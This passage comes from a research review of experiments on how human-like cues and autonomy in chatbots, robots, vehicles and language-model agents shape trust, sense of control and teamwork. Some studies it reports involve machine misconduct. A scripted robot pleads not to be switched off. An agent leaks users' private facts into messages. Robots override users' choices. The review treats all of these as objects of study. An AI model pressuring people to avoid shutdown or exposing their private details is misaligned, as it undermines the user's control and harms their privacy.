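Their four questions about those capacities also partly describe what a self-driving car does, since they covered the car's intelligence and its ability to sense its surroundings, foresee events and plan a route. A person can rate a self-driving car highly for sensing its surroundings without attributing anything human to it. Much of the rise from 2.63 to 5.86 may therefore reflect a correct understanding of the car's functions. The further rise to 7.30 is better evidence of anthropomorphism, because Iris had no additional driving abilities.

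People also blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash than they blamed the unnamed self-driving car and its makers. Waytz and colleagues suggest that Iris seemed more competent, and that people rarely blame a competent driver when someone else hits them. The other driver was clearly at fault in this crash, so a name and voice might not reduce the blame on an agent that causes an accident.

### When an agent's manner and its apparent autonomy conflict

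*Living up to the chatbot hype* (Araujo, 2018) tested all four combinations of two chatbots and two descriptions, and found that chatbot and description interacted in their effect on social presence. Participants asked a chatbot to change the delivery address for an imaginary order of flowers. Some used Emma, which wrote in informal language and which they greeted with "hello". Others used ChatBotX, which wrote in formal, computer-like language and needed the command "start". Beforehand, half read only that they would be using a "virtual agent". The other half read that it was "powered by artificial intelligence (AI)" and used machine learning to hold conversations automatically. The description did not change how the chatbots worked.

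Averaged over the 175 people in the final sample, neither the chatbot's style nor its description had a significant effect on social presence. But among people who had read the AI description, Emma scored 1.03 points higher than ChatBotX on a ten-point scale, while the two chatbots did not differ significantly among those who hadn't read it. The AI description lowered ChatBotX's score by 0.95 points and had no significant effect on Emma's. The pattern was similar when participants rated how likeable, sociable, friendly and personal the chatbot was, with the AI description lowering ChatBotX's score by 1.29 points.

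In the equations above, *k* was not zero. Araujo suggests that people judged Emma mainly by its human-like cues, but that the AI description made them more aware that ChatBotX was a machine because it had no such cues. If autonomy works the same way, a shop that tells customers its agent acts alone has more reason to give it a human name like Emma than a shop that tells them nothing.

However, Araujo varied the description of the chatbot's technology, not its supervision. The word "automatically" suggests autonomy, but people who read only "virtual agent" may have assumed that nobody approved its replies either. The experiment is therefore closer to the studies of whether people think they are dealing with a human or a machine than to a comparison of supervised and unsupervised agents.

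Araujo's results also give uncertain support to the social-presence path. Araujo tested whether human-like cues improved opinions of the flower company by increasing social presence. The cues appeared to strengthen customers' emotional connection with the company this way (indirect effect 0.24, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.35), but not their satisfaction or general attitude. The narrow interval is puzzling because an indirect effect cannot be much more certain than its least certain step, and the first step in all three analyses, from cues to social presence, was not significant on average.

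A machine can also suggest autonomy through its own behaviour. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, almost all students, spent about ten minutes with the humanoid robot Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With half of them, Nao was social: it joked, talked about its preferences and said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the rest, it was functional and only recorded each answer before moving on.

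An experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao begged half of each group not to and said that it was scared. Horstmann and colleagues intended this objection as a sign that the robot had a will of its own, although a hidden experimenter controlled it throughout. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who did not.

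Nao's manner had no significant effect on whether people left it on, either alone or in combination with its objection. But only one person left Nao on when it did not object, so there was little opportunity to see whether manner mattered in that condition. Manner and objection did interact in their effect on how long people hesitated before trying to switch Nao off.

| Average hesitation in seconds | Nao stayed silent | Nao objected |
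|---|---|---|
| Social manner | 5.05 | 6.19 |
| Functional manner | 4.28 | 14.36 |

The objection delayed participants by about 1 second after a social conversation and 10 seconds after a functional one. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the reverse, that a plea would work best from a robot that had already talked about its feelings. They suggest that participants who had heard Nao chat about its birthday were used to such remarks, while the others needed time to reconcile Nao's first sign of emotion with their impression of a machine.

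These hesitation times are weaker evidence than the decisions. They leave out the people who never tried to switch Nao off, nearly all of whom had heard the objection, so the remaining groups may differ in more than the robot's behavior. The group with the longest average hesitation had a standard deviation of 15.39 seconds, larger than the average itself, so a few very slow participants could account for much of the effect. A pause may also reflect curiosity. People with a high affinity for technology hesitated longer after an objection, and Horstmann and colleagues think they may have been waiting to see what the robot would do next.

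It is also unclear how much of the objection's effect came from apparent autonomy, because the plea was an emotional cue as well as an assertion of will. Of the 14 people who left Nao on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. It would help separate these effects to compare the plea with a calm announcement that the robot will stay on to finish saving its data, which would show independence without fear.

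In the experiments by Araujo and by Horstmann and colleagues, the hint of autonomy mainly changed reactions to the machine-like version. It made ChatBotX seem less social, but made people slower to switch off the functional Nao. Perhaps a friendly, talkative agent already gives people a settled impression, while their impression of a plain one depends more on whatever else they learn about it. The direction of the effect would then depend on what that information suggests. Being told about machine learning draws attention to the machinery, while hearing a plea suggests a character with wishes. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two experiments, which used very different measures.

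### More perceived mind without more trust

The social-presence path and Waytz and colleagues' theory both imply that people trust a machine more the more human it seems. *Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* (2025) describes an exception. An experiment with 84 people varied whether the agent in an automated vehicle called drivers by name and whether it expressed emotions. Drivers who encountered both cues were more likely to perceive an experiential mind in the vehicle, meaning a capacity to feel, than drivers who encountered only one. But they behaved less trustingly than drivers whose vehicle only expressed emotions. They also found the vehicle less useful than either single-cue group did, and were less inclined to use it than drivers it only called by name.

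The effects of social cues therefore do not simply add up, even when the agent's autonomy stays the same. The study connects the result with the "uncanny valley of mind", the idea that a machine becomes unsettling when it seems to have too much of a mind. The study compared using both cues with using only one, so using both may still be better than using neither. Each group also had only about 21 people.

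If autonomy also makes an agent seem more able to feel, it could act as an extra human-like cue. Pauketat and colleagues' participants linked the two, rating an assistant that could feel as far more autonomous than one that could not. Greater autonomy might then raise trust in a plain agent but lower it in an expressive agent that already seems almost too human. The second equation would curve downwards at high levels of social presence, and the interaction between human-like cues and autonomy would be negative. Neither the name-and-emotion experiment nor the older car studies tested this. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, human-like appearance and high autonomy may have been too mild, even together, to reach the point where trust starts to fall.

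A cue can also lose its value when an agent fails. In *Vehicle politeness in driving situations* (2019), polite instructions during normal driving increased the vehicle's social presence and people's satisfaction and willingness to use it, but they made the experience worse when something went wrong. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) describes a related risk, that a very human-like appearance can lead people to expect more intelligence than the agent has, which causes discomfort and reduces trust. Both problems could be more serious for autonomous agents. If the shop's owner reads every draft, the worst ones never reach customers, but an agent that writes to customers alone will sometimes send a warm, polite message about the wrong parcel.

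### Tone and autonomy in language-model agents

There appear to be no experiments, or at most very few, that independently vary both a language-model agent's autonomy and its tone or persona. Most research from 2025 and 2026 varies one and keeps the other fixed.

Several studies vary only the agent's manner, not how much it can do without approval. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people take part in more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone else thinks or feels) predicted both trust and how human the chatbot seemed. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness. The effects were stronger for personal subjects such as relationship advice. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared four agents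 that differed in demeanour and in whether they adapted their opinions to the user's. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared artificial teammates that had the same access to information but either a supportive or a contrarian persona.

Other studies vary an agent's autonomy but not its conversational style. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, an agent wrote messages for 450 participants in group chats with simulated colleagues or relatives. Depending on the condition, the agent asked for approval of every message, asked only when it detected sensitive information, or sent every message without asking. Participants trusted the agent that never asked about as much as the one that always asked, and trusted the one that asked selectively more than the one that always asked. The study tested each level of autonomy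 with different levels of access to personal information, but did not test whether a warmer or colder style would change these results.

In the closest experiment to the missing one, *When Interfaces "Act for You"* (2026), 72 people completed shopping tasks with a chat-based assistant that either only made recommendations or also acted, for instance by adding items to the cart and applying coupons. Participants could undo its actions. Half saw minimal statements from the assistant, and half saw a preview of what it would do and why. People trusted the assistant less when it acted, but the preview and explanation reduced this loss, so the cue was more helpful at the higher level of autonomy. That result may not extend to a friendly tone or a human name, because neither lets customers check what the assistant is about to do.

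People also trusted the shopping assistant less when it acted, whereas they trusted Lee and colleagues' driving agent more when it had greater autonomy. Full autonomy made little difference to trust in the group-chat agent. The task may explain these differences. People choose a self-driving car so that it will drive, but someone who asks for shopping advice may still want to make the decision. If so, the way autonomy interacts with human-like cues may also depend on the task, and results from cars are a poor basis for predicting how customers will respond to an agent that sends email.

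Some recent studies vary autonomy and manner together. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a pilot study with a robot that operated autonomously, found that people trusted a responsive version more than a reactive one. But the responsive robot both offered help unprompted and adapted its dialogue to the person, so either its initiative or its manner could have produced the difference. Initiative alone can also create a persona. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) compared conversational AIs that spoke up more or less readily, and one reminded a participant of an overeager language-exchange partner with little sense of the social context.

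*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) found no significant difference in how much control people felt between an assistant that started conversations about their content feed and one that waited for them to start (p = 0.51). The designers had made the proactive assistant gentle. For example, it would observe that the feed was 70% food rather than tell the user to diversify, and it changed nothing until the user clicked. An experiment that varied both initiative and tone would show whether people accept the same initiative from a bossier assistant.

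An agent's manner and autonomy also go together in workplaces. Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) were most comfortable with language models they described as tools, and they associated this description with human review and human responsibility for decisions. Some designed interfaces to reinforce the view of the model as a tool. In such companies, the agents that sound like tools will tend to be the closely supervised ones, so a survey of their users could not separate the effect of tone from the effect of supervision.

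Designers can choose an agent's human-like cues and its level of autonomy separately. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of proactive assistants, treats autonomy and communication style as separate user preferences. A user can want brief messages and still expect the assistant to ask before it acts. Researchers could adapt the group-chat experiment by giving its agent either a warm or a neutral style and having it either wait for approval or send messages without it. They would first need to check that people perceive the style as equally warm at both levels of autonomy. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction between style and autonomy of half a standard deviation, they would need about 125 people in each of the four groups, or 500 in total, slightly more than the 450 in the original experiment.

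## The user's sense of control and of working in a team

An agent's freedom to act also changes how people see their own part in the work. Suppose the shop's owner used to answer every complaint and now shares the inbox with an agent that may answer first. The owner may feel less in control of what customers hear, may come to see the agent as a colleague, or both. Perceived control over the agent's behaviour differs from the sense of agency, which is psychologists' term for the feeling of causing results through one's own actions. An owner who cannot predict the agent's wording may still feel that they caused the customers' satisfaction.

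### Steering together with a robot

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards objects with a joystick while software guided it too. The system mixed the two commands using a weight α between 0 and 1:

*output* = α × *robot's command* + (1 − α) × *user's command*

At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the software chooses the direction. If the user pushes straight ahead but the shortest path to a can lies 40 degrees to the left, an α of 0.5 sends the arm 20 degrees to the left, provided the two commands are equally strong. The arm moved only while the user was pressing the joystick, so even at α = 1 the user could stop it.

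With a higher α, people performed better but had a weaker sense of agency. Collier and colleagues draw on the comparator model, a theory that people compare the result they expected from an action with what happened. The larger the mismatch, the less they feel that they caused the result. In the example, the arm departs from the user's command by 0, 20 and 40 degrees as α rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Collier and colleagues propose using this angle to estimate a user's sense of agency while the robot is running. If the model is right, autonomy should only slightly weaken the sense of agency when the robot does what the user was about to do anyway.

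Setting up a machine can also make people feel in control of what it later does alone. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked people to rate their sense of agency as users of household robots with four levels of autonomy. Users largely kept their sense of agency when a robot acted by itself if they had programmed it. Ratings also depended on whether a third party programmed or operated the robot. An owner who wrote an agent's refund rules may therefore feel more in control of its messages than one who bought it ready-made, even if neither owner reads the messages. For risky tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, people preferred robots that left them more control.

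### A partner that might act first

People can feel less in control because a partner might act, even when it does nothing. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) tested this with a game. A circle grew on the screen, and participants lost fewer points the later they pressed a key to stop it. But if nobody stopped it in time, it turned red and they lost the maximum. They played some rounds alone and others with Bobby, a virtual partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was programmed to act in 30% of rounds, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its full size.

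After each round, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. They also estimated the time between the key press and when the circle changed colour. Le and colleagues analysed only rounds in which the participant had stopped the circle. In the second experiment, they added rounds in which Bobby watched but could not act.

| Average score | Alone | Bobby only watching | Bobby able to act |
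|---|---|---|---|
| Reported control, first experiment (123 people) | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
| Reported control, second experiment (102 people) | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Estimated time ÷ actual time, first experiment | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Estimated time ÷ actual time, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Reported control fell by about 5 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second when Bobby could act. It hardly changed when Bobby only watched, so the presence of an artificial partner was not enough to reduce it. Le and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to act is harder when people must also consider what a partner might do, and that responsibility then seems divided, as it does among bystanders in an emergency. They build on *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo et al., 2020), which found a similar loss of control with a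 physical robot but not with a mechanical pump. The partner may therefore have to seem capable of acting intentionally for people to feel less in control.

The time estimates measure temporal binding, a perceived shortening of the time between one's own act and its effect. A tone sounded when the participant pressed the key, and the circle changed colour roughly a second later. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. In the first experiment, the ratios of estimated to actual time were 0.98 and 0.91, which for a gap of 800 milliseconds means estimates of about 784 and 728 milliseconds. The ratio was 1.10 when participants watched the circle stop by itself, so the gap seemed shorter when they had acted.

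Many psychologists treat stronger binding as a sign of an automatic sense of agency that does not depend on conscious judgment. By this measure, participants felt more like the cause of the outcome when Bobby could act, although they reported less control. Le and colleagues propose that the two measures capture different processes. To rate their control, participants had to judge consciously who was responsible, and Bobby was a candidate. Binding may depend more on having a choice. Alone, participants had to press the key to avoid the worst result, but with Bobby they could leave it to him. Earlier studies found stronger binding when people had more options. People may also need to keep closer track of which actions are their own when a partner can act too.

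The evidence on binding is weaker than the evidence on reported control. In the first experiment, the data were only 2.3 times as likely if Bobby's ability to act affected binding as if it did not. Le and colleagues also found no significant difference in binding between rounds when Bobby could act and rounds when it only watched. The figures for that comparison are inconsistent. The test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.25 and the effect size implies one of about 0.05, but the paper gives 0.202. The second experiment therefore leaves open whether a partner must be able to act to strengthen binding.

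Researchers also disagree about what binding measures. Some have found it after involuntary movements and between events that nobody intended, so it may reflect a perceived causal link rather than a feeling of agency. An owner who shares an inbox with an agent might show stronger binding after sending a reply, yet correctly report less control over what customers hear.

### Robots that disobey

Bobby had the same aim as the participants, but an agent may also override a person's instructions. Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, ran four online experiments with a game in which participants chose a box for a robot to collect. Each box was worth points, and some robots could disobey and take a different one. If a participant picked a box worth five points, a robot with what Woźniak and colleagues call helpful autonomy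 might take one worth eight, while a robot with same-outcome autonomy would take another worth five.

The first two experiments also included a fully obedient robot and one that acted at random. The random robot's choices could presumably leave participants worse off, but none of the robots disobeyed in order to produce a worse result. The experiments therefore mainly compared better outcomes with equal ones.

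Participants generally trusted helpful robots more than same-outcome robots in a game played afterwards. The exception was a robot that tried to prevent losses but did so unreliably. In the first two experiments, participants felt more in control of the same-outcome robot than of the helpful one. In the last two, which had no obedient or random robot, they felt more in control of the helpful ones. Perhaps people who had met an obedient robot judged control by whether a robot followed their choice, and the others judged it by whether they got the points they wanted. Whatever the reason, a control rating depends partly on which other agents the person has just used.

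Woźniak and colleagues also measured the sense of joint agency. *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues* (Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues) defines this as a feeling of control over both one's own and a partner's actions when acting together. *Me and we* (Van der Wel, 2015) asks how much of people's sense of control in such situations comes from the group's control and how much from their own contribution. If it comes mostly from the group, a capable partner could make a person feel more in control while leaving them less to do.

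People who felt more in control of a robot that could depart from their instructions usually felt more joint agency with it. In the paper's *Supplementary Materials S3*, the correlations for these robots range from 0.49 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Feeling in control is therefore compatible with feeling like a partner, although some of the correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything. With the fully obedient robot, the correlations were close to zero in one experiment and 0.21 in the other, and neither was significant. Perceived control correlated significantly with trust in only 2 of 14 comparisons.

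Ratings of joint agency and cooperativeness for the helpful robots formed two clusters, so an average would describe few participants. Some participants seem to have seen the robots' disobedience as teamwork, and others as the robots ignoring them.

### From tool to teammate

Theorists have often assumed that the more autonomous an agent is, the more people feel part of a team. Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment, *Is it me or is it us*. Each of the 94 participants worked with an agent at three levels of autonomy (none, partial and high). They rated how much they and the agent depended on each other's work, how distinct their roles were, whether the agent was a team member or a tool, and how strongly they identified with the team.

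All four ratings were higher with partial autonomy than with none, but Müller and colleagues found no difference in any of them between partial and high autonomy. Because every participant experienced all three levels, differences between people cannot explain these results. But participants could notice what changed between levels, and some may have adjusted their ratings to match what they thought the researchers expected.

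Participants' explanations suggest why the ratings stopped rising. Once the agent had partial autonomy, people judged it as a team member more by other things, such as its collaboration, communication and human-like cues. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) proposes a similar threshold, in which people can feel they are in a team with an agent only if they see it as pursuing goals to at least a minimal degree. They must also sense that both sides support each other. An agent with no autonomy would fail the first condition, and giving more autonomy to an agent that already meets it would not help it meet the second.

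These explanations are weaker evidence than the ratings, because people do not always know what influenced them. A classroom experiment that varied an agent's manner but not its autonomy supports part of the account. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) placed an AI teammate called Alex Ivy in the group chats of 17 student teams for five weeks. It decided when to speak, for example when a team agreed too quickly or a member fell silent. It challenged ideas in nine teams, and in the other eight it encouraged quiet members and drew attention to overlooked contributions.

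Students called the supportive version a teammate more often but rated it as less helpful in every session. Evidently, seeing an agent as a teammate is different from finding it useful. Teams with the supportive agent also rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end. The evidence for this change is tentative because it comes from only 17 teams and a three-question measure with modest reliability. Nixon and colleagues also revised both versions of the agent after the first session, which could explain some of the change.

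In a study described by the University of Arizona, people identified less with their team when AI agents outnumbered humans. When the numbers were equal, people were more likely to see a split between the human and AI sides. An owner who gets on well with one agent may therefore feel less like part of a team when working with three, even if none of them becomes more autonomous.

### When two levels of autonomy show no difference

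Partial and high autonomy may still differ in their effects, even though the comparison detected no difference. With the same 94 people in both conditions, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√94, or about 0.10 standard deviations of the individual differences, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the result. If the observed difference were exactly zero, the interval would exclude anything larger than a small effect. An observed advantage of 0.15 for high autonomy would also be non-significant, but its interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.35, which includes differences that a designer might care about.

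Researchers can use an equivalence test to distinguish these cases. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, perhaps 0.3, and then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. With 94 people, an observed difference of zero passes because its interval runs from −0.17 to 0.17, but a difference of 0.15 fails because its interval reaches 0.32.

Le and colleagues compared how much control people reported in rounds played alone and in rounds with Bobby watching. The Bayes factor was about five, meaning the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. This is moderate support for the view that a watching partner does not reduce people's sense of control, and stronger support than a non-significant p-value alone would give.

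Even a well-supported average effect of zero can hide opposite reactions. High autonomy could make half the participants feel more like part of a team and the other half less, leaving the average unchanged. The two clusters in Woźniak and colleagues' ratings suggest this is possible. An equivalence result would also apply only to the two settings tested, so it would be weak evidence about an agent that runs all night or writes to customers.

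Müller and colleagues found that feelings of teamwork rose up to partial autonomy, but they found no difference between partial and high autonomy. They describe this relationship as an inverted U with its peak at partial autonomy, but a rise followed by a plateau fits their results better, because an inverted U requires a fall after the peak. If the relationship is a plateau, designers could give an agent more than partial autonomy without making it seem less like a teammate, which an inverted U would rule out.

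### Teamwork under unequal authority

A moderately autonomous agent may feel like a teammate, but it rarely has as much authority as the people it works with. If an agent answers complaints for a shop, the owner can overrule it or switch it off, and has to pay for any refund it promises. But the agent may have more influence over what happens, because it reads every complaint and replies within seconds.

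Some researchers question the word "teammate" for this reason. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 experiments on human–AI teams, in which nearly half of the supposed teammates were assistants that acted only when told to. Qadri and colleagues studied a more independent agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It had its own account and a friendly persona, and could file bug reports, schedule meetings and message colleagues unprompted. In 17 interviews, its users had no settled idea of what it was or how to treat it. The researchers warn about giving such a system a colleague's privileges when it has none of a colleague's social obligations and little of the unwritten knowledge that teams rely on.

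A feeling of teamwork can still be useful. An owner who sees the agent as a colleague may be more likely to tell it that a customer has just been bereaved, which no delivery record would show. People also seem able to enjoy collaborating with an agent without treating it as an equal. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), experienced programmers rated their enjoyment of working with coding agents, compared with working without them, at 5.11 out of 6 on average. They still preferred to lead the discussion and do the thinking themselves. But these programmers could judge the agents' code, which is harder for someone who relies on an agent for expertise they lack.

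*From Passive Tools to Autonomous Teammates* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment, covering 160 team-weeks, that compared levels of agent autonomy in software teams. More autonomy improved performance by giving the agent the influence of an expert. It also raised the agent's social status, which made people comply blindly and take less part in the work, offsetting some of the gain. Wang and colleagues recommend that organisations build a final human check into the workflow.

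Their result is evidence against deference more than against teamwork, because people can feel close to a teammate without deferring to it. Giving an agent a junior position might reduce deference, but an owner could still become fond of the junior "colleague" and approve its refunds because questioning them feels unkind. In *Low rank human like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, people trusted lower-ranked human-like agents more and took more of the blame themselves.

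People can also feel more or less responsible or in control than they really are. Woźniak's research page, *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, describes a follow-up in which people steering a humanoid robot felt less responsible for the outcome the more the robot did by itself. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, the group-chat experiment, people felt more in control when the agent asked only about risky messages than when it asked every time or never. But when the agent could use their personal information without restriction, only 62.7% noticed that its messages contained details they had marked as sensitive.

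The employees Qadri and colleagues interviewed favoured letting an agent earn autonomy gradually instead of having it from the start. This would let the working relationship develop while people kept the authority to limit the agent's autonomy. It would work best if teams granted autonomy separately for each kind of task, since an agent's success at scheduling meetings is weak evidence of whether it should promise refunds.

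## Trust in agents that ask before acting and agents that do not

If a shop's agent can schedule deliveries alone but must check with the owner before promising a refund, the owner will regularly receive confirmation requests. Each request limits the agent's autonomy, because nothing goes to the customer until the owner answers, and it is also a social cue. When the agent writes "This customer wants 80 euros back. Shall I agree?", the owner may see deference, care for the shop's money, or a sign that the agent can't handle a simple complaint.

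When an agent asks before acting, an owner who takes this as a sign of care may start to trust its other messages, while one who takes it as a sign of incompetence may want to check those too. It is hard to tell which owner is right from the wording of the question, and easier from how often the agent asks and what it asks about. An agent that asks only about large refunds seems to know which decisions matter, but one that also asks whether to thank a customer does not seem to.

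### How often people want an agent to ask

In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people watched commercial agents carry out tasks such as planning a trip. They checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the others. Seven disliked waiting until the end, since an early mistake could spoil everything after it. But one of them said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Another 48 people then compared approving only the final result with approving the work at intervals. Thirty-nine preferred the intervals, which also cut the average completion time by 13.54%.

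The researchers chose the intervals with a model that minimises the expected time for a task. As a simplified example, suppose a task has 12 one-minute steps, each with a 5% chance of an error, and a check takes half a minute. If the check finds an error, the agent repeats every step since the last check. A stretch of *k* steps then takes (*k* + 0.5)/0.95^*k* minutes on average. The task takes 23.1 minutes with one check at the end, 18.9 with a check after every step and 16.3 with a check after every third step. If the chance of an error falls to 1%, the best interval is six steps, which saves only 0.3 minutes over a single check at the end. Saving time is therefore a weaker reason to interrupt the user when the agent is very reliable.

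An agent that asks before risky actions may still need to ask what its user wants. In the user study for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order. But participants were frustrated when it chose among several valid options without consulting them, even when the choice carried little risk.

Too many questions also burden users. Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy controls for web agents, said that having control made them trust an agent more, but that constant privacy decisions defeated the purpose of automation. The study also concluded that knowing about a privacy risk without being able to act on it was worse for users than not knowing. These findings rest on people's own accounts of what affected them, so measuring how requests affect trust would require an experiment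 that assigns people to agents that ask more or less often.

### Selective requests and private details

The most detailed experiment of this kind is the group-chat study by Zhang and colleagues, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. Before the chat, participants gave real information about themselves, including three facts they did not want the others in the chat to learn. The agent then wrote five messages on their behalf.

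Zhang and colleagues gave the agent all the information about the participant (called "basic personalisation" in an earlier version of the paper), everything except the private facts, or nothing. They crossed these conditions with the three approval settings (always, selective and never), with 50 participants in each combination. The selective agent asked only about messages that a separate model flagged as sensitive. When the agent knew the private facts, it revealed at least one of them in every participant's chat.

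In the regression, an agent that knew everything and asked selectively before acting scored 0.490 points higher on a seven-point trust scale than one that knew everything and always asked, with a standard error of 0.223. One that never asked scored 0.085 points lower than the one that always asked, which was not a significant difference.

| Trust compared with the baseline | Always asked | Asked about sensitive messages | Never asked |
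|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew everything | 0 | +0.490 | −0.085 |
| Agent knew everything except private facts | +0.880 | +0.650 | +0.864 |
| Agent knew nothing about the participant | +0.968 | +0.868 | +0.650 |

Keeping private facts from the agent raised trust by 0.880 points when the agent always asked, but by only 0.160 points when it asked selectively (0.880 plus the interaction coefficient of −0.720). Zhang and colleagues conclude that selective asking makes people less sensitive to how an agent handles their data.

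Selective asking was an advantage only for the agent that could leak private facts. It scored 0.230 points lower than always asking when the agent knew everything except those facts, and 0.100 points lower when the agent knew nothing about the participant. Neither difference is significant with groups of this size. Averaged over all three rows, selective asking has an advantage of about 0.05 points, so the 0.490 gain is not a general benefit of asking less often.

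### People who never received a request

The agents in the lower two rows had no private facts to reveal, so the selective agent seems never to have asked the 100 people who used it in those rows anything. Zhang and colleagues write that everyone they kept in the selective condition had received at least one correct warning. But they define a correct warning as one about a private fact that was actually in the message, so only the 50 people whose agent knew such facts could have received one. When the researchers later checked all 2,250 messages by hand, they found three false alarms, none in the other two selective groups.

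In practice, those people used an agent that sent every message by itself. Their condition differed from the never-asking one only in that the researchers had told them the agent would ask about sensitive content. The two selective groups averaged 0.759 points above the baseline, and the corresponding never-asking groups averaged 0.757. Telling people the agent would ask therefore made almost no difference on average, although the margin of error is about 0.3 points. Trust increased only where the agent stopped and asked.

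The increase also depends on correct warnings. Zhang and colleagues replaced 11 people because the detector had missed a private fact and had never given them a correct warning, and three more because of false alarms. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a selective agent after seeing it catch at least one leak. Some users of a real agent would see it reveal something private without ever having asked them about anything.

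A missed leak may reduce trust more than a good request raises it. Among participants whose agent knew their private facts, those for whom the detector missed at least one leak trusted the agent 0.58 points less than the others (p = 0.012). However, the researchers did not randomly assign missed leaks. An agent that revealed more gave the detector more chances to fail, so the lower trust may partly be a reaction to the number of leaks.

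Designers can reduce missed leaks by making the detector more cautious, but the agent will then ask more needless questions. The detector in the experiment, GPT-4o, flagged 316 of the 377 messages that contained private facts. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the same messages, it flagged 370. It also flagged 106 harmless messages, so more than a fifth of its requests would have been unnecessary. An agent that interrupts people over harmless messages may seem incompetent rather than careful, but false alarms were too rare in the experiment to test this.

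### Feeling in control and stopping leaks

Zhang and colleagues explain the increase in trust through participants' perceived control over the agent, rated on a five-point scale. Among people whose agent knew their private facts, selective asking raised this rating by 0.48 points compared with always asking. Each additional point of perceived control was associated with 0.42 more points of trust. Multiplying these figures gives an indirect effect of 0.20 points, about two-fifths of the total increase of 0.490. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.39, so the indirect effect could be very small.

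Perceived control also helps to explain the interaction. When the agent always asked, keeping private facts from it raised perceived control by 0.66 points. Multiplying this by 0.42, the coefficient for the effect of perceived control on trust, implies an indirect effect of 0.28. The paper reports the indirect effect as 0.42, which is the coefficient for the second step alone. Selective requests raised perceived control even when the agent knew the private facts, so data protection could add less. As in Lee and colleagues' driving study, the causal direction is uncertain.

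People felt more in control when the agent consulted them less, but only with the agent that leaked. The share of participants who felt in control ranged from 42% among those whose agent knew everything and never asked to 86% among those whose agent always asked and had no private facts to reveal. Approving each message seems to give people a strong sense of control as long as the drafts contain nothing alarming.

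Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and make them responsible for finding every problem. Fatigue is doubtful here because participants had only five messages to approve. The selective agent also didn't give them better information, since the same warnings about sensitive content appeared in all three conditions. The conditions differed in whether the agent stopped only at the flagged messages. Participants may have seen this selectivity as good judgment or as care for their privacy. The researchers did not ask them what they thought a request meant, so this social explanation is untested. Any effect of the agent's tone is also untested.

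The selective agent was not clearly better at protecting privacy. Among participants whose agent knew their private facts, 34 of the 50 in the selective group noticed sensitive information in the agent's messages, compared with 31 of 50 in the always-asking group. That difference of three people could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues treat it as an improvement. Of those who noticed, 28 in the selective group (56% of the whole group) and 30 in the always-asking group (60%) removed at least one private detail, although the selective group trusted the agent more.

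### One question before a business trip

Trust hardly differed between the agent that always asked and the one that never did. A larger experiment that compared only these two approaches had a similar result. In *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026), employed adults in Germany used a chatbot to request a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version submitted the request as soon as it had enough details, while the other listed the details and waited for the participant to confirm them.

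Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot, how free they had felt to decide things for themselves, and how transparent, easy to use and useful it was. The abstract lists 451 participants, but the analysis includes 462. A test of all five ratings together found a barely significant difference between the versions (p = 0.047). None of the five differed significantly on its own, and the adjusted p-value for trust was 1.000. The combined test detects a difference but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether people preferred to be asked.

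With about 230 people using each version, the margin of error for the difference in trust is about 0.18 standard deviations, so the experiment would probably have detected a large effect of asking but could have missed a small one.

Younger participants rated the chatbot as more transparent and more useful, whichever version they used. Hennekeuser and colleagues suggest that chatbots could infer a user's age and adjust how often they ask for confirmation. Their data give little support for this, because age did not significantly change the effect of asking on the five ratings, either together (p = 0.159) or individually.

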